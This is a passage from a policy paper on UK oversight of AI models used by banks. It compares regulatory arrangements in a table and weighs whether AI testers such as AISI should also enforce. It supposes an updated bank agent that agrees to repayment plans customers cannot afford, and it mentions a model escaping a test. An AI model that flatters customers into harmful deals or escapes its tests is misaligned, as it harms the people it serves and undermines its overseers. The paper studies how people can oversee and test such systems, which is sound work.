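| Does the agent hold up against hostile inputs? | In part | In part, with shared testers | Mostly, but the developer may ignore the findings | Largely | Largely for the model, less so for the bank's set-up |
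| What changes when the developer updates the model? | In part | In part, with faults compared across sectors | Better, if the developer gives notice | Largely, because notice is compulsory | Largely |
| Could many banks using the same model fail together? | Largely, with the Treasury | Little added, since the Bank of England is outside the DRCF | Largely, with better evidence on shared faults | Largely | Worse, unless it works closely with the Bank of England |
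| Is the model dangerous whatever the bank does? | No | No | It can find out but not act | Largely, within the limits of British jurisdiction | Largely, within the same limits |

These ratings are judgements, and someone who thought that developers would always cooperate could reasonably rate the adviser higher. A forum changes least because it mainly shares existing knowledge. An adviser makes a large difference to the two rows on hostile inputs and dangerous models, and needs no Act of Parliament. A single AI regulator handles problems in the model better than problems in the bank.

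Suppose that after a model update the bank's agent starts agreeing repayment plans that customers cannot afford. The FCA notices the complaints and asks the bank, which shows that it has changed nothing. If AISI can only advise, the FCA can send it the conversations, and AISI staff might reproduce the fault on the public version and write to the developer. A large developer would probably respond, but it could choose when. A technical regulator could order the developer to disclose what it had changed and to keep the old version available until it had repaired the new one. It could also warn the MHRA, because a model that agrees too readily with customers may also agree too readily with patients. A single AI regulator could do the same, but it would need people from the FCA to recognise unaffordable plans.

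A drawback of dividing the work is that information has to move between bodies with different legal duties. Sector regulators would need permission to pass on faults they found at particular firms, and the technical regulator would need permission to tell them about flaws that a developer regarded as a trade secret. Somebody would also have to settle disputes over whether a fault lay in the model or in the bank's instructions to it, since each company would have a reason to blame the other. Without clear rules on these points, a technical regulator and thirteen sector regulators could together know less than a single body would.

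### Whether testers should also enforce

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI, and there are several reasons for keeping testing and enforcement apart.

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that people speak more openly to a body that can't punish them. In 1976 the American aviation regulator handed its confidential reporting scheme to NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove names from the reports before they pass on the lessons. Similarly, AI developers' engineers now explain to AISI's testers how their safeguards work, and they might say much less if the testers could use the answers in a case against the company.

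A body that both tests and enforces also has a reason to defend its test results. If it had fined a developer because of a test, its staff would find it awkward to report later that the test was flawed. Testers also help developers fix problems, and an institute that had helped redesign a safeguard would be badly placed to punish the developer when it failed. Similarly, a regulator that has helped a firm through a regulatory sandbox may be slow to see the firm's faults.

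There is also a constitutional reason. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and the committee thought the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide it. A scientist can estimate how far a model would help someone attack a hospital's network, but people whom Parliament can question should decide whether that is reason enough to keep a useful product from everyone else.

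The MHRA, the medicines regulator, is a counterexample. It both assesses drugs and enforces the rules, and companies still bring it their data because they cannot sell without its approval. The argument from candour is therefore strongest while access is voluntary. Compelling access by law would weaken the argument but not eliminate it, because a law can force a company to hand over a model and documents much more easily than it can make an engineer volunteer her concerns.

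Separating enforcement from testing also has drawbacks. The enforcing body needs its own staff who understand the tests, or it will have to take a more expert party's word, as sector regulators do. Those staff would come from the same small pool of specialists, and if a new regulator took 20 from an institute with 100, the institute would lose a fifth of its capacity. Each handover between the two bodies also takes time, and a developer may be days from releasing a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

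The hardest problem is deciding what testers must report to the regulator. If they had to report everything, developers would treat them as the regulator and tell them as little as possible, but if they could keep everything confidential, the regulator might learn of a dangerous model only after its release. NASA's scheme sets limits in advance by excluding accidents and crimes from its promise of confidentiality. A new regulator could demand access to models, and AISI could test them under a similar rule. Testers would keep ordinary weaknesses between themselves and the developer while it fixed them, but would have to report any escape from a test and any model above a published threshold of danger. Developers would argue about the threshold, and it would need frequent revision by people who understood the tests well enough to know when it was out of date.
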